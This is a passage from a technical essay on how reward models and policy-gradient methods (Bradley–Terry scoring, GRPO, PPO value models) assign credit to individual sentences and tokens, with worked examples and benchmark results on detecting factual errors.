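The figures also assume that the developer designs each comparison to narrow down which sentence is false. Ordinary comparisons can be far less informative. If a judge would prefer answer A to answer B whichever of A's sentences was false, the verdict provides no information about where the error is, and neither would more verdicts on the same pair.

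Pairs that differ in a single edit avoid this problem. Suppose a developer corrects only the third sentence of A, and judges prefer the corrected version 86% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the corrected version scores 1.8 points higher, and the whole difference comes from that edit. A's score can still be divided among its five sentences in many ways, but the developer no longer needs to choose one. Researchers have also used such pairs to train models.

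Two answers that a model writes separately will almost never differ in only one sentence, so someone has to create such pairs deliberately. Even then, the comparison shows whether a particular change helps, which does not always identify the faulty sentence. If one sentence in an answer says the Earth is closest to the Sun in January and another says it is farthest away that month, changing either one removes the contradiction, so judges who do not know the facts may like both changes equally.

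### Learning a good policy from totals alone

One theoretical result seems to suggest the opposite. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare learning from a label on every step with learning from a single total for the whole trajectory. They prove that, under certain conditions, learning from the total is statistically no harder, apart from factors that grow as a power of the number of steps.

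Their method fits a reward for each step so that the sums match the observed totals as closely as possible. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected total of a policy $\pi$, and $\hat J(\pi)$ its expected total under the fitted reward. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error satisfies

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of trajectories, and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions that the method chooses from. The sign $\lesssim$ means "at most, apart from a constant factor". The coverage measure $C$ is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the policy $\pi$ takes an action in a state to how often the data contain that action in that state.

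The bound shrinks as the number of trajectories $n$ grows, so totals alone are enough to estimate the value of a policy. However, "no harder apart from a power of $H$" can still allow a large difference, because $n$ must grow in proportion to $H^3$ to guarantee a given accuracy. For 100 steps, that is a factor of a million. This is an upper bound, so far fewer trajectories may be enough.

Jia and colleagues extend the result to pairwise comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model. The bound has the same form, with $n$ counting comparisons, but it has an extra factor of $V e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the highest total a trajectory can have on a scale that starts at zero. If $V$ is 3, this factor is about 1,200. This kind of dependence on $V$ is typical of the Bradley–Terry model because when the gap between two answers is large, the same one wins nearly every time, so the verdicts provide little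 information about the exact size of the gap.

This is consistent with the proof about potential shaping, because the bound concerns the value of a policy. Suppose the true rewards for answer A penalize sentence 3, which is false, while the fitted reward matches the true total for every answer but gives each of A's sentences 0.24. Then $\hat J(\pi)$ equals $J(\pi)$ for every policy and the error in the bound is zero, even though the fitted reward for sentence 3 is wrong by 1.44.

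In their proof, Jia and colleagues had to account for errors in the step rewards that might cancel within a trajectory. They consider a state that many trajectories pass through. What happens after that state does not depend on how the trajectory reached it, so later errors cannot cancel a different earlier error for each path. If the totals are nearly right, the error accumulated before that state must be nearly the same for every path. An accumulated error that depends only on the state is a potential, so the step rewards can be wrong in exactly the way that potential shaping allows.

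Another theorem in the same work shows that many different step rewards can lead to the same policy. If a developer uses the advantages of any policy as the step rewards, the best policy stays the same. When each action leads to only one next state, as in text generation, this is potential shaping with that policy's expected future reward as the potential. Each choice of policy therefore divides the score among the steps in its own way.

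The coverage condition is also much harder to meet for language models than it first appears. In a game or a robot task, many paths lead to the same state, so the data can cover every state well without containing every path. In text generation, the state is the whole prefix, and the last state plus the last token is the complete answer. $C$ must therefore be at least as large as the ratio of any complete answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. $C$ also can't exceed the largest such ratio, so the two are equal. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss DPO.

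If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to choose each token of a 200-token answer, it is $1.1^{200}$, or about 190 million, times as likely to write the whole answer. The drift penalty discourages such changes but does not rule them out for every answer. Jia and colleagues prove an improvement from coverage of whole trajectories to coverage of states, but it does not help when each prefix counts as a separate state.

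### When the effect of an early step fades

In the opposite direction, Emadi (2026) proves in *The Critical Horizon* that, under some conditions, the number of samples needed to judge an early step from final outcomes grows exponentially with the step's distance from the end. The theory covers factory lines where only the finished product is tested and AI reasoning where only the final answer is checked.

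The theorem considers two hypotheses about step $t$ in a process of $H$ steps, for example that the step was sound or that it contained an error. Everything else works the same way under both. To tell them apart with a combined error probability of at most $\epsilon$, a test needs at least

$$n \geq \frac{(1 - \epsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t} \Delta^2}$$

outcomes, provided that the denominator is no more than 1. $\Delta^2$ measures how much the two hypotheses differ in the states they produce just after step $t$. The number $\eta$, which is less than 1, is the largest share of this difference that can survive each later step.

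For example, reasoning might be either on track or off track, with a 5% chance of switching at each step. Then $\eta$ is $(1 - 2 \times 0.05)^2$, or 0.81. If $\Delta^2$ and $\epsilon$ are both 0.1, judging a step 25 steps before the end takes at least about 1,600 outcomes. For a step 50 steps before the end, the minimum is about 305,000. A check halfway between that step and the end would reduce the minimum to about 1,600, so there is reason to expect step labels to help with long solutions. Emadi also constructs a case in which the required number of outcomes grows at this exponential rate, so a better proof could not remove the growth without stronger assumptions.

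The assumptions are restrictive, though. The process must have abstract states, such as the claims a proof has established so far, and the next state may depend only on the current one. Every step must make earlier states harder to tell apart, and the last state alone must determine the outcome. Emadi leaves estimating $\eta$ and $\Delta^2$ from data to future work, so the numbers above illustrate the formula and do not describe any particular language model.

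These conditions fit a mathematical solution marked only on its final result, because a later step can correct an early mistake or make it irrelevant. They fit poorly when a judge reads a piece of prose in full, because later true sentences do not undo the false sentence in answer A. That sentence affects the judgment less only to the extent that other errors hide it or the judge has stopped paying attention.

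The bound also applies only to tests based on outcomes. A learner that can read the intermediate steps could use outcomes to learn which late results usually lead to success, then judge earlier steps by whether they lead to those results. The theorem does not show that such a learner would need exponentially many samples.

Emadi argues that the result of Jia and colleagues does not apply to long reasoning because coverage worsens exponentially as steps are added. Coverage does worsen this way if every prefix is a separate state, but then different prefixes never merge, so the blurring that the exponential bound depends on does not occur. With abstract states, coverage can be good. For example, if each state can follow any other with probability at least 5%, the data reach every state at least 5% of the time at each step, so no policy can visit a state more than 20 times as often as the data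 do.

The two results are compatible even where both apply, because they concern different quantities. An early error that hardly changes the chance of success is hard to detect from outcomes. For the same reason, missing it has little effect on the estimated value of a policy. A developer could therefore accurately estimate how often a policy succeeds and still be unable to tell which early step in a failed solution was wrong.

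## What reward models learn from whole-answer labels

Unlimited comparisons would determine the total score of every answer, but a reward model is a neural network fitted to a limited number of pairs, and it has to score answers that were not among them. It scores them using whatever features helped predict the judges' verdicts. The loss falls whenever the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's, whether or not the feature that raised it was the judge's reason.

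### How far length alone can go

If judges prefer the long answer in 65 of 100 pairs that each contain one long and one short answer, a scorer that uses only length can predict 65% of the verdicts correctly. Giving every long answer 0.62 and every short one zero produces an average loss of 0.647, compared with 0.693 for a scorer that gives every answer the same score. The value 0.62 gives the lowest loss because $\sigma(0.62)$ is 0.65, which matches the long answers' actual win rate.

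The judges may have preferred the long answers because they covered more of the question, not because they were long. If length and coverage always go together in the training pairs, a scorer based on length has the same loss as one based on coverage. The two scorers disagree later, when a policy writes a long answer that covers very little.

Suppose that in 2 of every 100 pairs, exactly one answer contains a false statement, and that answer loses 80% of the time. A perfect detector of false statements, with no information about the other 98 pairs, would predict 50.6% of the verdicts correctly, with a loss of 0.689. Length lowers the loss about twelve times as much, even though a false statement affects the verdict more in the pairs where it occurs.

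The example makes detecting false statements look easier than it is, because it treats them all as a single feature. Length is the same property in every pair, but a false claim about the Earth's orbit and a wrong date for a treaty may have no words in common, and a dataset may contain only a pair or two about either. The network has to use knowledge it acquired before this training to score both low. Headings, lists and a confident tone are more like length, since they are easy to detect and differ in most pairs. Judges also overlook errors, so some of the labels favour the false answer.

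A reward model could still learn to detect errors. Adding an error detector to the length scorer would lower the loss further, so training on enough reliable labels should produce a network that uses both.

### Style against substance

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) measured how much an answer's style affects the score a reward model gives it. Their benchmark has 1,327 prompts, each with a right and a wrong answer. For the chat prompts, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers, and people checked the results. The other prompts cover maths, code and safety. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. A reward model succeeds on a pair if it gives the right answer the higher score. A pair is "easy" if the right answer has the more elaborate style and "hard" if the wrong one does.

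The best reward model in 2024 succeeded on 89.0% of the easy pairs and 46.6% of the hard ones, below the 50% expected from chance. The answers had essentially the same content in both cases, so the 42-point gap comes from style. The model's average of 70.1% was also raised considerably by its score of 95.7% in safety, compared with 60.6% in maths and 54.5% in code.

In one example, a single wrong word barely changed a reward model's score. The model gave 4.48 to a correct answer stating that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which makes it false. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that difference gives the correct sentence a 50.2% chance of being preferred. A longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66, higher than the correct one.

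Reward models that score correctness separately from verbosity can still have trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. RM-Bench tested one such model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, and found that its correctness scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in maths and code.

Reward models have improved greatly since then. In 2025, Liu and colleagues (a different team) released the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which they trained using only the Bradley–Terry loss on whole-answer labels. The table compares two of them with the best model of 2024. All three started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

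| Reward model | Easy | Same style | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 26 million curated pairs | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 92.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, with corrected pairs added | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 96.0% |

For the last version, the team took pairs they had discarded as mislabelled and reversed the verdicts. Label quality seems to explain much of the progress. In an earlier experiment, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model, while adding curated pairs kept raising the score. The starting model also matters. A version built on Qwen3, with the same number of parameters and the same curated data, reached only 70.1% on the hard pairs.

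Whole-answer labels can therefore teach a network to put substance before style, but many newer reward models do much worse at this. In *RightDiff*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that training on the verdict alone encourages shortcuts such as length and formatting, and that a model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Before giving a verdict, their model lists the differences between two answers and marks which ones matter. In training, it earns a reward only if its verdict is right, and the size of the reward depends on how well its list matches a reference list. It averaged 76.1% on RM-Bench, the best result in their comparison, which did not include Skywork-Reward-V2.

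### Answers that differ by a single error

The sharpest test of error detection changes only one detail of an answer. *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) applies this test to a whole-answer reward that was not learned from human preferences. For each of four kinds of task, a program made each of 100 correct answers wrong with the smallest possible edit, such as replacing the final number in a maths solution or changing `==` to `!=` in code. The correct version got the higher reward in 91.5% to 100% of comparisons.

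So a single score for a whole answer can fall sharply because of a very small error. But the edits may have been unusually easy to detect. Changing the final number in a maths solution makes it contradict the working, and the reward may have fallen because of that contradiction.

Small errors in formal proofs, which a computer can check, are much harder to detect. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) includes incorrect proofs that differ only slightly from correct ones. When language models judged the proofs one at a time, Claude Opus 4.5 was 52% accurate on these, GPT-5.2 was 40% accurate, and no model tested exceeded 54%. The judges were language models, not reward models that output a single number, and newer models have since replaced both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

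The position of an error also affects whether a model detects it. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) had a model write answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. For every 1,000 tokens, they inserted a false or harmful statement into one copy of the answer and a true or harmless counterpart at the same place in another copy, which gave 7,200 pairs. An ordinary reward model from 2024 was more accurate when the errors came late in the answer, and the answer's length made little difference. GPT-4o, used as a judge, was less accurate on longer answers and on errors in the middle.

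Huang and colleagues suggest that the ordinary reward model had learned to rely on the end of its input because training pairs begin with the same prompt and differ only after it. They did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, the same false sentence could lower an answer's score by different amounts depending on where it appeared.

### Ranking whole answers on new prompts

Reward models are best at ranking complete answers, the task they are trained on. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are real user questions that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. In most of the test, a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best Skywork-Reward-V2 model averages 86.5%.

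The reward model scores 87.9% on factual accuracy. Some of the wrong answers in that test come from models that Malik and colleagues instructed to make subtle factual errors, although the four answers also differ in other ways. The reward model does worst, at 67.8%, on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", where a single letter anywhere in the text can make an answer wrong.

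Some of the factuality labels are wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined 20 suspicious prompts from this part of the benchmark and found that about half were mislabeled. These roughly ten prompts are about 2% of the 475 in the set, enough to make small differences between the top scores unreliable.

Reward models can also score close to far more expensive judges. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, Liu and colleagues report 83.4% for their best model and 86.2% for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, at its highest setting. On the knowledge questions, their model scored 79.9% and o3-mini 67.5%. Long answers are harder to judge. On Long-form RewardBench, where preferred answers average about 3,200 tokens, the best of more than 20 models scored 74.9%. Other language models produced that benchmark's labels, except for the maths problems, so the score partly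 measures agreement with those models.

A reward model that predicts verdicts well on new prompts may do less well with new judges. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained a standard reward model on one dataset and found that it predicted 92.6% of the verdicts in held-out pairs from the same source. It predicted 71.7% of the verdicts in the UltraFeedback comparisons and 61.9% of those in Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data. Models trained on UltraFeedback and Helpful-Harmless reached 81.1% and 72.2%, respectively, on their own datasets. The drop could come from different kinds of prompts, different standards of judgment, or shortcuts that worked only in the first dataset.

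### Wording and meaning

How a reward model computes its score affects how much it depends on surface wording. In a standard reward model, the final layer computes the score from the network's hidden representation of the complete answer, a long list of numbers that encodes much of the text's meaning. DPO instead computes the score from a language model's probabilities. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) call the first kind explicit and the second implicit. They trained both kinds from the same language models, with the same comparisons and loss.

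To explain the differences, they calculated how training on one pair changes the score of a new answer. If the hidden representations stay fixed, the change for an explicit reward model is

$$\Delta r(\text{new}) = \eta \, g \, \langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{\text{preferred}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the training step, $g$ is the probability that the model gave to the wrong verdict before the step, and each $h$ is the hidden representation of a prompt with an answer. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two representations point in similar directions. A new answer's score rises if its representation is more like that of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one, and its exact words affect the change only through that representation.

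When an implicit reward model trains on an answer, its score for a new answer changes by a sum over pairs of tokens, one from each answer. Each term contains a factor that is positive when the two tokens are the same and can be negative when they differ, especially if each token would have been likely in the other's place. Raising the score of an answer that begins with "yes" can therefore lower the score of one that begins with "certainly".

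Razin and colleagues also prove a result for the extreme case in which every answer is a single token and the representations stay fixed. Each token has its own weights in the layer that produces the probabilities, and training on a pair changes only the weights of the two tokens in it. Two tokens that never occurred in training keep their original relative odds, so their implicit scores are equal and accuracy on them stays at 50%. An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if their representations separate good answers from bad.

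In a simple experiment, researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds ranked the original phrases perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, as we would expect from the negative factors in the calculation.

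The gap was smaller on realistic data. The next table gives the average accuracy of six language models after training on UltraFeedback.

| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The explicit models lost almost nine points when the wording changed, so they also depended on it to some extent. The implicit models did better on maths and code, and Razin and colleagues leave open why. This fits an earlier result on RM-Bench, much of which is maths and code, where models trained with DPO beat ordinary reward models trained on the same data by 2 to 5 points.

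Some researchers had suspected that implicit reward models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle in which the solution is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Implicit models ranked correct routes above incorrect ones 99.3% of the time but could not produce any correct routes themselves.

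### Detecting an error and locating it

A reward model fails to detect an error if its score hardly changes when someone corrects the error, as in the example of Schrödinger's cat. Another model may detect the error without showing where it is. If correcting the third sentence of answer A raises the score, the model has detected the error, but a developer who has only the original answer sees a score of 1.2, which a dull answer with no errors could also get. High accuracy on pairs that differ by one error is therefore evidence that a model detects errors, but not that it shows where they are.

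The standard loss for a reward model uses only the number the network outputs after the last token. The network can also output a number after each earlier token, and in principle a sharp drop during the third sentence would point to a mistake there. But training does not directly make those earlier numbers meaningful, because the loss ignores them.

Nikulkov measured these earlier outputs in standard reward models built on seven language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The dataset had about 80,000 comparisons, a tenth of which were held back for testing. At the last token, the preferred answer had the higher score in 83.9% to 93.5% of test pairs. Halfway through both answers, it had the higher score in only 48.0% to 60.1%. Standard models trained and tested on Helpful-Harmless and UltraFeedback were also close to chance at the halfway point, at 53.3% and 52.6%.

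A low halfway score is partly expected, because the output at a given token depends only on the text up to that point, and the part that decides the comparison may come later. If the five sentences of answer A are equally long, the halfway point falls in the middle of the third, before the false claim is complete. Even an ideal reader would correctly predict fewer verdicts from half of each answer than from the whole. But the missing text can't explain the entire drop, because a model trained with Nikulkov's remedy, which trains the earlier outputs too, correctly predicts many more verdicts from the same half-answers.

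The earlier outputs of a standard model also fluctuate. In the one based on Llama 3.1, they typically changed by about 3 points from one token to the next. A gap of that size between two complete answers would mean a 95% chance that the higher-scoring one wins. Nikulkov also gave a standard model a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8. Its outputs were too noisy to show which number was wrong.

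## What happens when one score trains every word of an answer

To train the policy, the algorithm has to use an answer's single score to adjust the probability of every token in the answer, including the tokens of a false sentence.

### From a score to token probabilities

The algorithm tries to raise the policy's expected score $J$, which is the average score of the answers it writes. To do so, it estimates the gradient of $J$, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters $\theta$ raises $J$ fastest:

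$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x, y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

The expectation is over answers $y$ that the policy writes to a prompt $x$. Like the drift penalty, the sum has one term per token, and each term is the direction that makes the token $y_t$ more probable after the text before it, $y_{<t}$. The score for the whole answer multiplies every term, so the false third sentence of answer A gets the same 1.2 as the true sentences.

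This formula alone would make every answer with a positive score more likely, even a poor one. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, usually an estimate of the expected score, and replace $r(x, y)$ in the formula with the result, called the advantage $A_t$. Tokens with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage less likely. As Lambert explains, a baseline that does not depend on the chosen token leaves the average update unchanged. The probabilities of all possible next tokens always add up to one, so the baseline's contributions cancel on average. Subtracting the baseline still makes individual updates less noisy.

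The two usual algorithms, GRPO and PPO, differ mainly in the baseline they use. The examples below leave out the drift penalty.

### GRPO and the same credit for every token

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to the same prompt from the policy and uses their average score as the baseline. It subtracts this baseline from each answer's score, divides by the standard deviation of the scores, and assigns the result to every token of that answer.

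Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, and the first and third open with the same false sentence. The mean score is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.27.

| Answer | Opening sentence | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | 0.9 | +0.35 | +1.30 |
| 2 | true | 0.7 | +0.15 | +0.56 |
| 3 | false | 0.4 | −0.15 | −0.56 |
| 4 | true | 0.2 | −0.35 | −1.30 |

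Before scaling, the false sentence receives +0.35 from answer 1 and −0.15 from answer 3. Its tokens follow the same text in both answers, so the two updates lie along the same line and add up to +0.20, which makes the false sentence more likely. The reward model may even have penalised the sentence. For example, answer 1 might have scored 1.1 without it. If the sentence followed different text in each answer, the two updates would not line up exactly, but they would probably still have similar effects.

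When an answer scores well, training reinforces its filler along with any errors. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a solution that succeeds because of one correct step in the middle. GRPO reinforces every token in it equally, including an irrelevant preamble. Some newer methods divide the score among the parts of an answer before updating the model.

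### PPO and its value model

PPO trains a value model to predict the final score from each prefix, meaning the prompt and the answer so far. In principle, the prediction should fall when the policy writes something that usually leads to a lower score. A setting called $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the advantage relies on these predictions. At the two extremes, for any token before the last,

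$$A_t = r - V_t \quad (\lambda = 1) \qquad\qquad A_t = V_{t+1} - V_t \quad (\lambda = 0)$$

where $V_t$ is the predicted score just before token $t$ and $V_{t+1}$ is the prediction just after it.

For the four answers, if each sentence counts as a single step and the value model is perfect, the expected score is 0.55 at the prompt, 0.45 after the false opening and 0.65 after the true one.

| Method | False sentence in answer 1 | False sentence in answer 3 | Total |
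|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, before scaling | +0.35 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| PPO, $\lambda = 1$ | +0.35 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| PPO, $\lambda = 0$ | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.20 |

With $\lambda = 1$, even a perfect value model gives the opening sentence the same credit as GRPO does, because that credit still depends on everything later in the answer. For a sentence in the middle, the value model removes the effect of earlier sentences but not of later ones. The fall from 0.55 to 0.45 counts directly against the false sentence only when $\lambda$ is lower.

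A low $\lambda$ requires accurate predictions, which value models for language have trouble providing. In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one during training on maths problems, where the reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They estimated the true value of a prefix by having the policy continue from it many times, then checked whether the value model correctly predicted a rise or fall in the chance of success between two points. It was right 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end, no better than a coin toss.

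In one answer, the policy wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution. Its chance of success fell by 0.992, but the value model predicted a rise of 0.036.

A larger value model may not solve this. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained value models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy. The models' errors were similar at every size and varied sharply with the random starting point of training. The researchers argue that a single pass through a network cannot do enough computation to predict how a solution will turn out. Their value model writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. It predicted success more accurately, and policies trained with it did better in the long run.

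The value of a prefix also depends on how the policy usually continues. Shan and colleagues found that even GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, predicted these values poorly without enough information about the policy.

*VinePPO* (2024) avoids the value model by sampling several continuations from intermediate points in the answer and averaging their rewards. This method beat ordinary PPO on several maths tasks, but the policy has to generate much more text.

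A judgment of a whole answer may be especially hard to predict from only the beginning of the answer. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an attempt to use PPO to train a model to critique code. The value predictions were unstable, which the researchers attributed to the fact that a critique's quality depends on accuracy, completeness and other aspects together. They switched to GRPO, which made training more reliable but gives every part of a critique the same credit.

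The value model's errors do less damage when $\lambda$ is 1, because the model then only supplies a baseline. The errors add noise but leave the average update unchanged. At lower values of $\lambda$, they can push the policy in the wrong direction. A developer who distrusts the value model has reason to choose $\lambda = 1$, but at that setting the model does the least to separate a false sentence from the text after it.

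### Why training works anyway

Giving every token the same credit is noisy, but it is close to right on average. At any point in an answer, the policy could continue with a false sentence or a true one. Good writing before that point raises the final score equally in both cases, so its effect cancels out. Over many answers, training therefore depends on the difference between the average final scores after the false sentence and after the true one.

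In a single group, the total credit for a false opening sentence is easy to calculate. If $k$ of $N$ answers contain it, the total before scaling is

$$k\left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)\left(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\right)$$

where the two averages are the mean scores of the answers with and without the sentence. In the example they are 0.65 and 0.45, which gives $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.20 = 0.20$. The sentence gained because the two answers containing it happened to score higher than the other two.

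Suppose the false sentence lowers the expected score by $d$, and a fraction $q$ of answers contain it. On average, an answer containing it scores $(1 - q)d$ below the mean. With $d = 0.2$ and $q = 0.5$, the sentence receives −0.10 per appearance, the same as with the perfect value model.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) analyze GRPO with rewards that depend only on the final answer. They prove that if sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than flawed reasoning does, then with large enough groups of sampled answers, sound reasoning has a positive expected advantage and flawed reasoning a negative one. They also acknowledge that the condition can fail. A model may have a bad habit that happens to produce right answers, and training can then reinforce it.

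To test the theory, the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on maths problems and had another model check the reasoning in its solutions. Among solutions with correct answers, the share with sound reasoning rose from the start of training, but slowly. After 180 steps, the trained model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

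The factor $1 - q$ may explain some of this slowness. When nearly all answers contain the same flaw, few answers without it are available for comparison. If all four answers in a group opened with the false sentence, their advantages would add up to zero, so the sentence would receive no net credit, however much it lowered the scores.

### How many answers it takes

Averaging needs enough answers for the effect of the error to stand out from everything else that affects the score. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the scores due to those other causes. In $N$ answers to one prompt, the difference between the average scores with and without the error has variance $s^2 / (Nq(1-q))$. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the error's total credit has a 95% chance of being negative when

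$$N \approx \frac{2.7\, s^2}{q(1-q)\,d^2}$$

With $s = 0.3$ and $d = 0.2$, a group of four answers, two with the error and two without, still rewards the error about 25% of the time. Penalizing the error 95% of the time takes a group of about 24 answers if half of all answers contain it, and about 615 if one in 100 does.

Length matters because each additional sentence is another cause of variation in the score. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits the credit that GRPO gives a token into the token's own contribution and those of all the other tokens, which act as noise. If each sentence adds its own independent merits and faults, $s^2$ grows in proportion to the number of sentences, and so does the number of answers needed. Scoring by the sentences' average quality instead of their total would not help, because $s$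 and $d$ would shrink by the same factor.

| Share of answers containing the error | Answers needed | Answers needed if each is ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 | 240 |
| 1% | 615 | 6,150 |
| 0.1% | 6,090 | 60,900 |

*Option-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to write code, derives the same growth in a different way. If the number of decisions that matter stays fixed, the signal-to-noise ratio under uniform credit falls with the square root of the program's length. To keep that ratio constant, the number of samples must grow in proportion to length.

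These figures treat each error separately. A policy that learns to avoid one kind of false statement on one prompt may also avoid similar statements on others, and so need fewer examples of each. But a long answer may contain many different errors, and training has to make all of them less likely.

A related theorem concerns how many trajectories are needed to learn a whole policy from total scores. Jia and colleagues had given an upper bound on this number, and Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out how fast it grows with the number of steps $H$ when learning from a fixed set of past trajectories. When each step is worth up to one point, the number needed to reach a given accuracy in the worst case grows as $H^4$, while the minimum with labels on every step grows as $H^3$. The extra factor of $H$ is 100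 for trajectories of 100 steps. Ren and Xie's method also works with pairwise comparisons, with the same main dependence on $H$ and additional factors from the Bradley–Terry model.

Ren and Xie's hardest case had only two possible actions at each step and no randomness in what followed, so the need for extra trajectories comes from combining many rewards into one number. Learning can require far more trajectories if the total is not a sum. Ren and Xie prove that when a trajectory scores 1 only if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, the number required can grow as $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps, and $2^{20}$ is about a million. Nearly every attempt scores 0, so the labels rarely separate a good step from a bad one. GRPO has the same problem when every answer in a group gets the same score, because all the advantages are then zero.

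### When more answers do not help

All of this depends on $d$, the amount by which the error lowers the reward model's score. If the reward model does not penalise the error, $d$ is zero and so is the expected credit. Each batch then makes the error more or less likely by chance, and using more answers only brings the average credit closer to zero.

A very small penalty is not much better. In RM-Bench's Schrödinger's cat example, the false sentence scored only 0.01 points below the correct one. Suppose a policy writes each sentence half the time and its scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. By the formula above, training would need about 108,000 answers to have a 95% chance of making the false sentence less likely.

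The longer version of the false sentence even scored higher than the correct sentence. If the policy had only those two options, training would make the false one more likely, and training on more answers would make that outcome more certain. A perfect value model would not prevent this, because PPO trains the value model to predict the reward model's score, not whether the sentence is true.

### Errors inside rewarded solutions

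In *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*, Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined whether errors keep receiving positive credit during real training, using the first 50 GRPO updates of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model. They had Claude Opus 5.5 mark the spans containing local errors in solutions with positive advantages from several points in training. The marked spans held between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens at each checkpoint. Without the total number of tokens, these counts show that errors persisted but not how common they were. The annotator, itself a model, may also have made mistakes.

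A slightly larger model got the right answer to a geometry problem, but its solution began with broken formulas, unnecessary table formatting and stray words in another language. GRPO gave the whole solution an advantage of 2.65. Lou and colleagues used groups of eight, in which a correct answer gets this advantage when the other seven are wrong. A correct answer gets a larger advantage when fewer others in its group are correct, and so does any faulty text it contains.

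Lou and colleagues also compared uniform credit with perfect step-level credit in an artificial task. Each trajectory is a series of independent choices among 100,000 options, a few of which earn a reward of 1 while the rest earn nothing. Uniform credit gives every choice the advantage of the whole trajectory, while step-level credit uses each choice's own reward. In real training, nobody has the true reward for every step. Step-level credit did better in every setting, and its lead grew with longer sequences, fewer good options and smaller groups. We would expect this from the averaging argument, because each of these changes makes the effect of one choice harder to pick out.

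In the maths experiments, a program sets the reward by checking only the final answer, so an error in the working that does not affect that answer does not lower the reward. A reward model trained on human judgments scores the whole answer and can penalise an error anywhere in it. The token counts are therefore weak evidence of how many errors survive in preference training. But GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whatever the source of the score, so any error in an answer that scores above its group's average receives positive credit. This happens whether the reward model failed to detect the error or the rest of the answer made up for it.

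Lou and colleagues' remedy, TACO, reduces the positive credit of unexpectedly improbable tokens. It compares the logarithm of a token's probability with the average log-probability under the policy at that point, so an improbable token loses credit where the policy put most of its probability on a few tokens, but not where many were plausible. With the standard settings, a token with a probability of 0.1% keeps about 19% of its credit if the policy gave almost all the probability to another token. TACO leaves negative credit unchanged, and in one analysis it reduced the credit of only about 1.9% of the tokens in answers with positive advantages.

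The table gives average accuracy on eight maths and science benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | TACO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 28.63% | 31.83% | 3.20 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.55% | 43.79% | 3.24 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.09% | 46.30% | 2.21 |
| Olmo-3-1025-7B | 43.96% | 46.59% | 2.63 |

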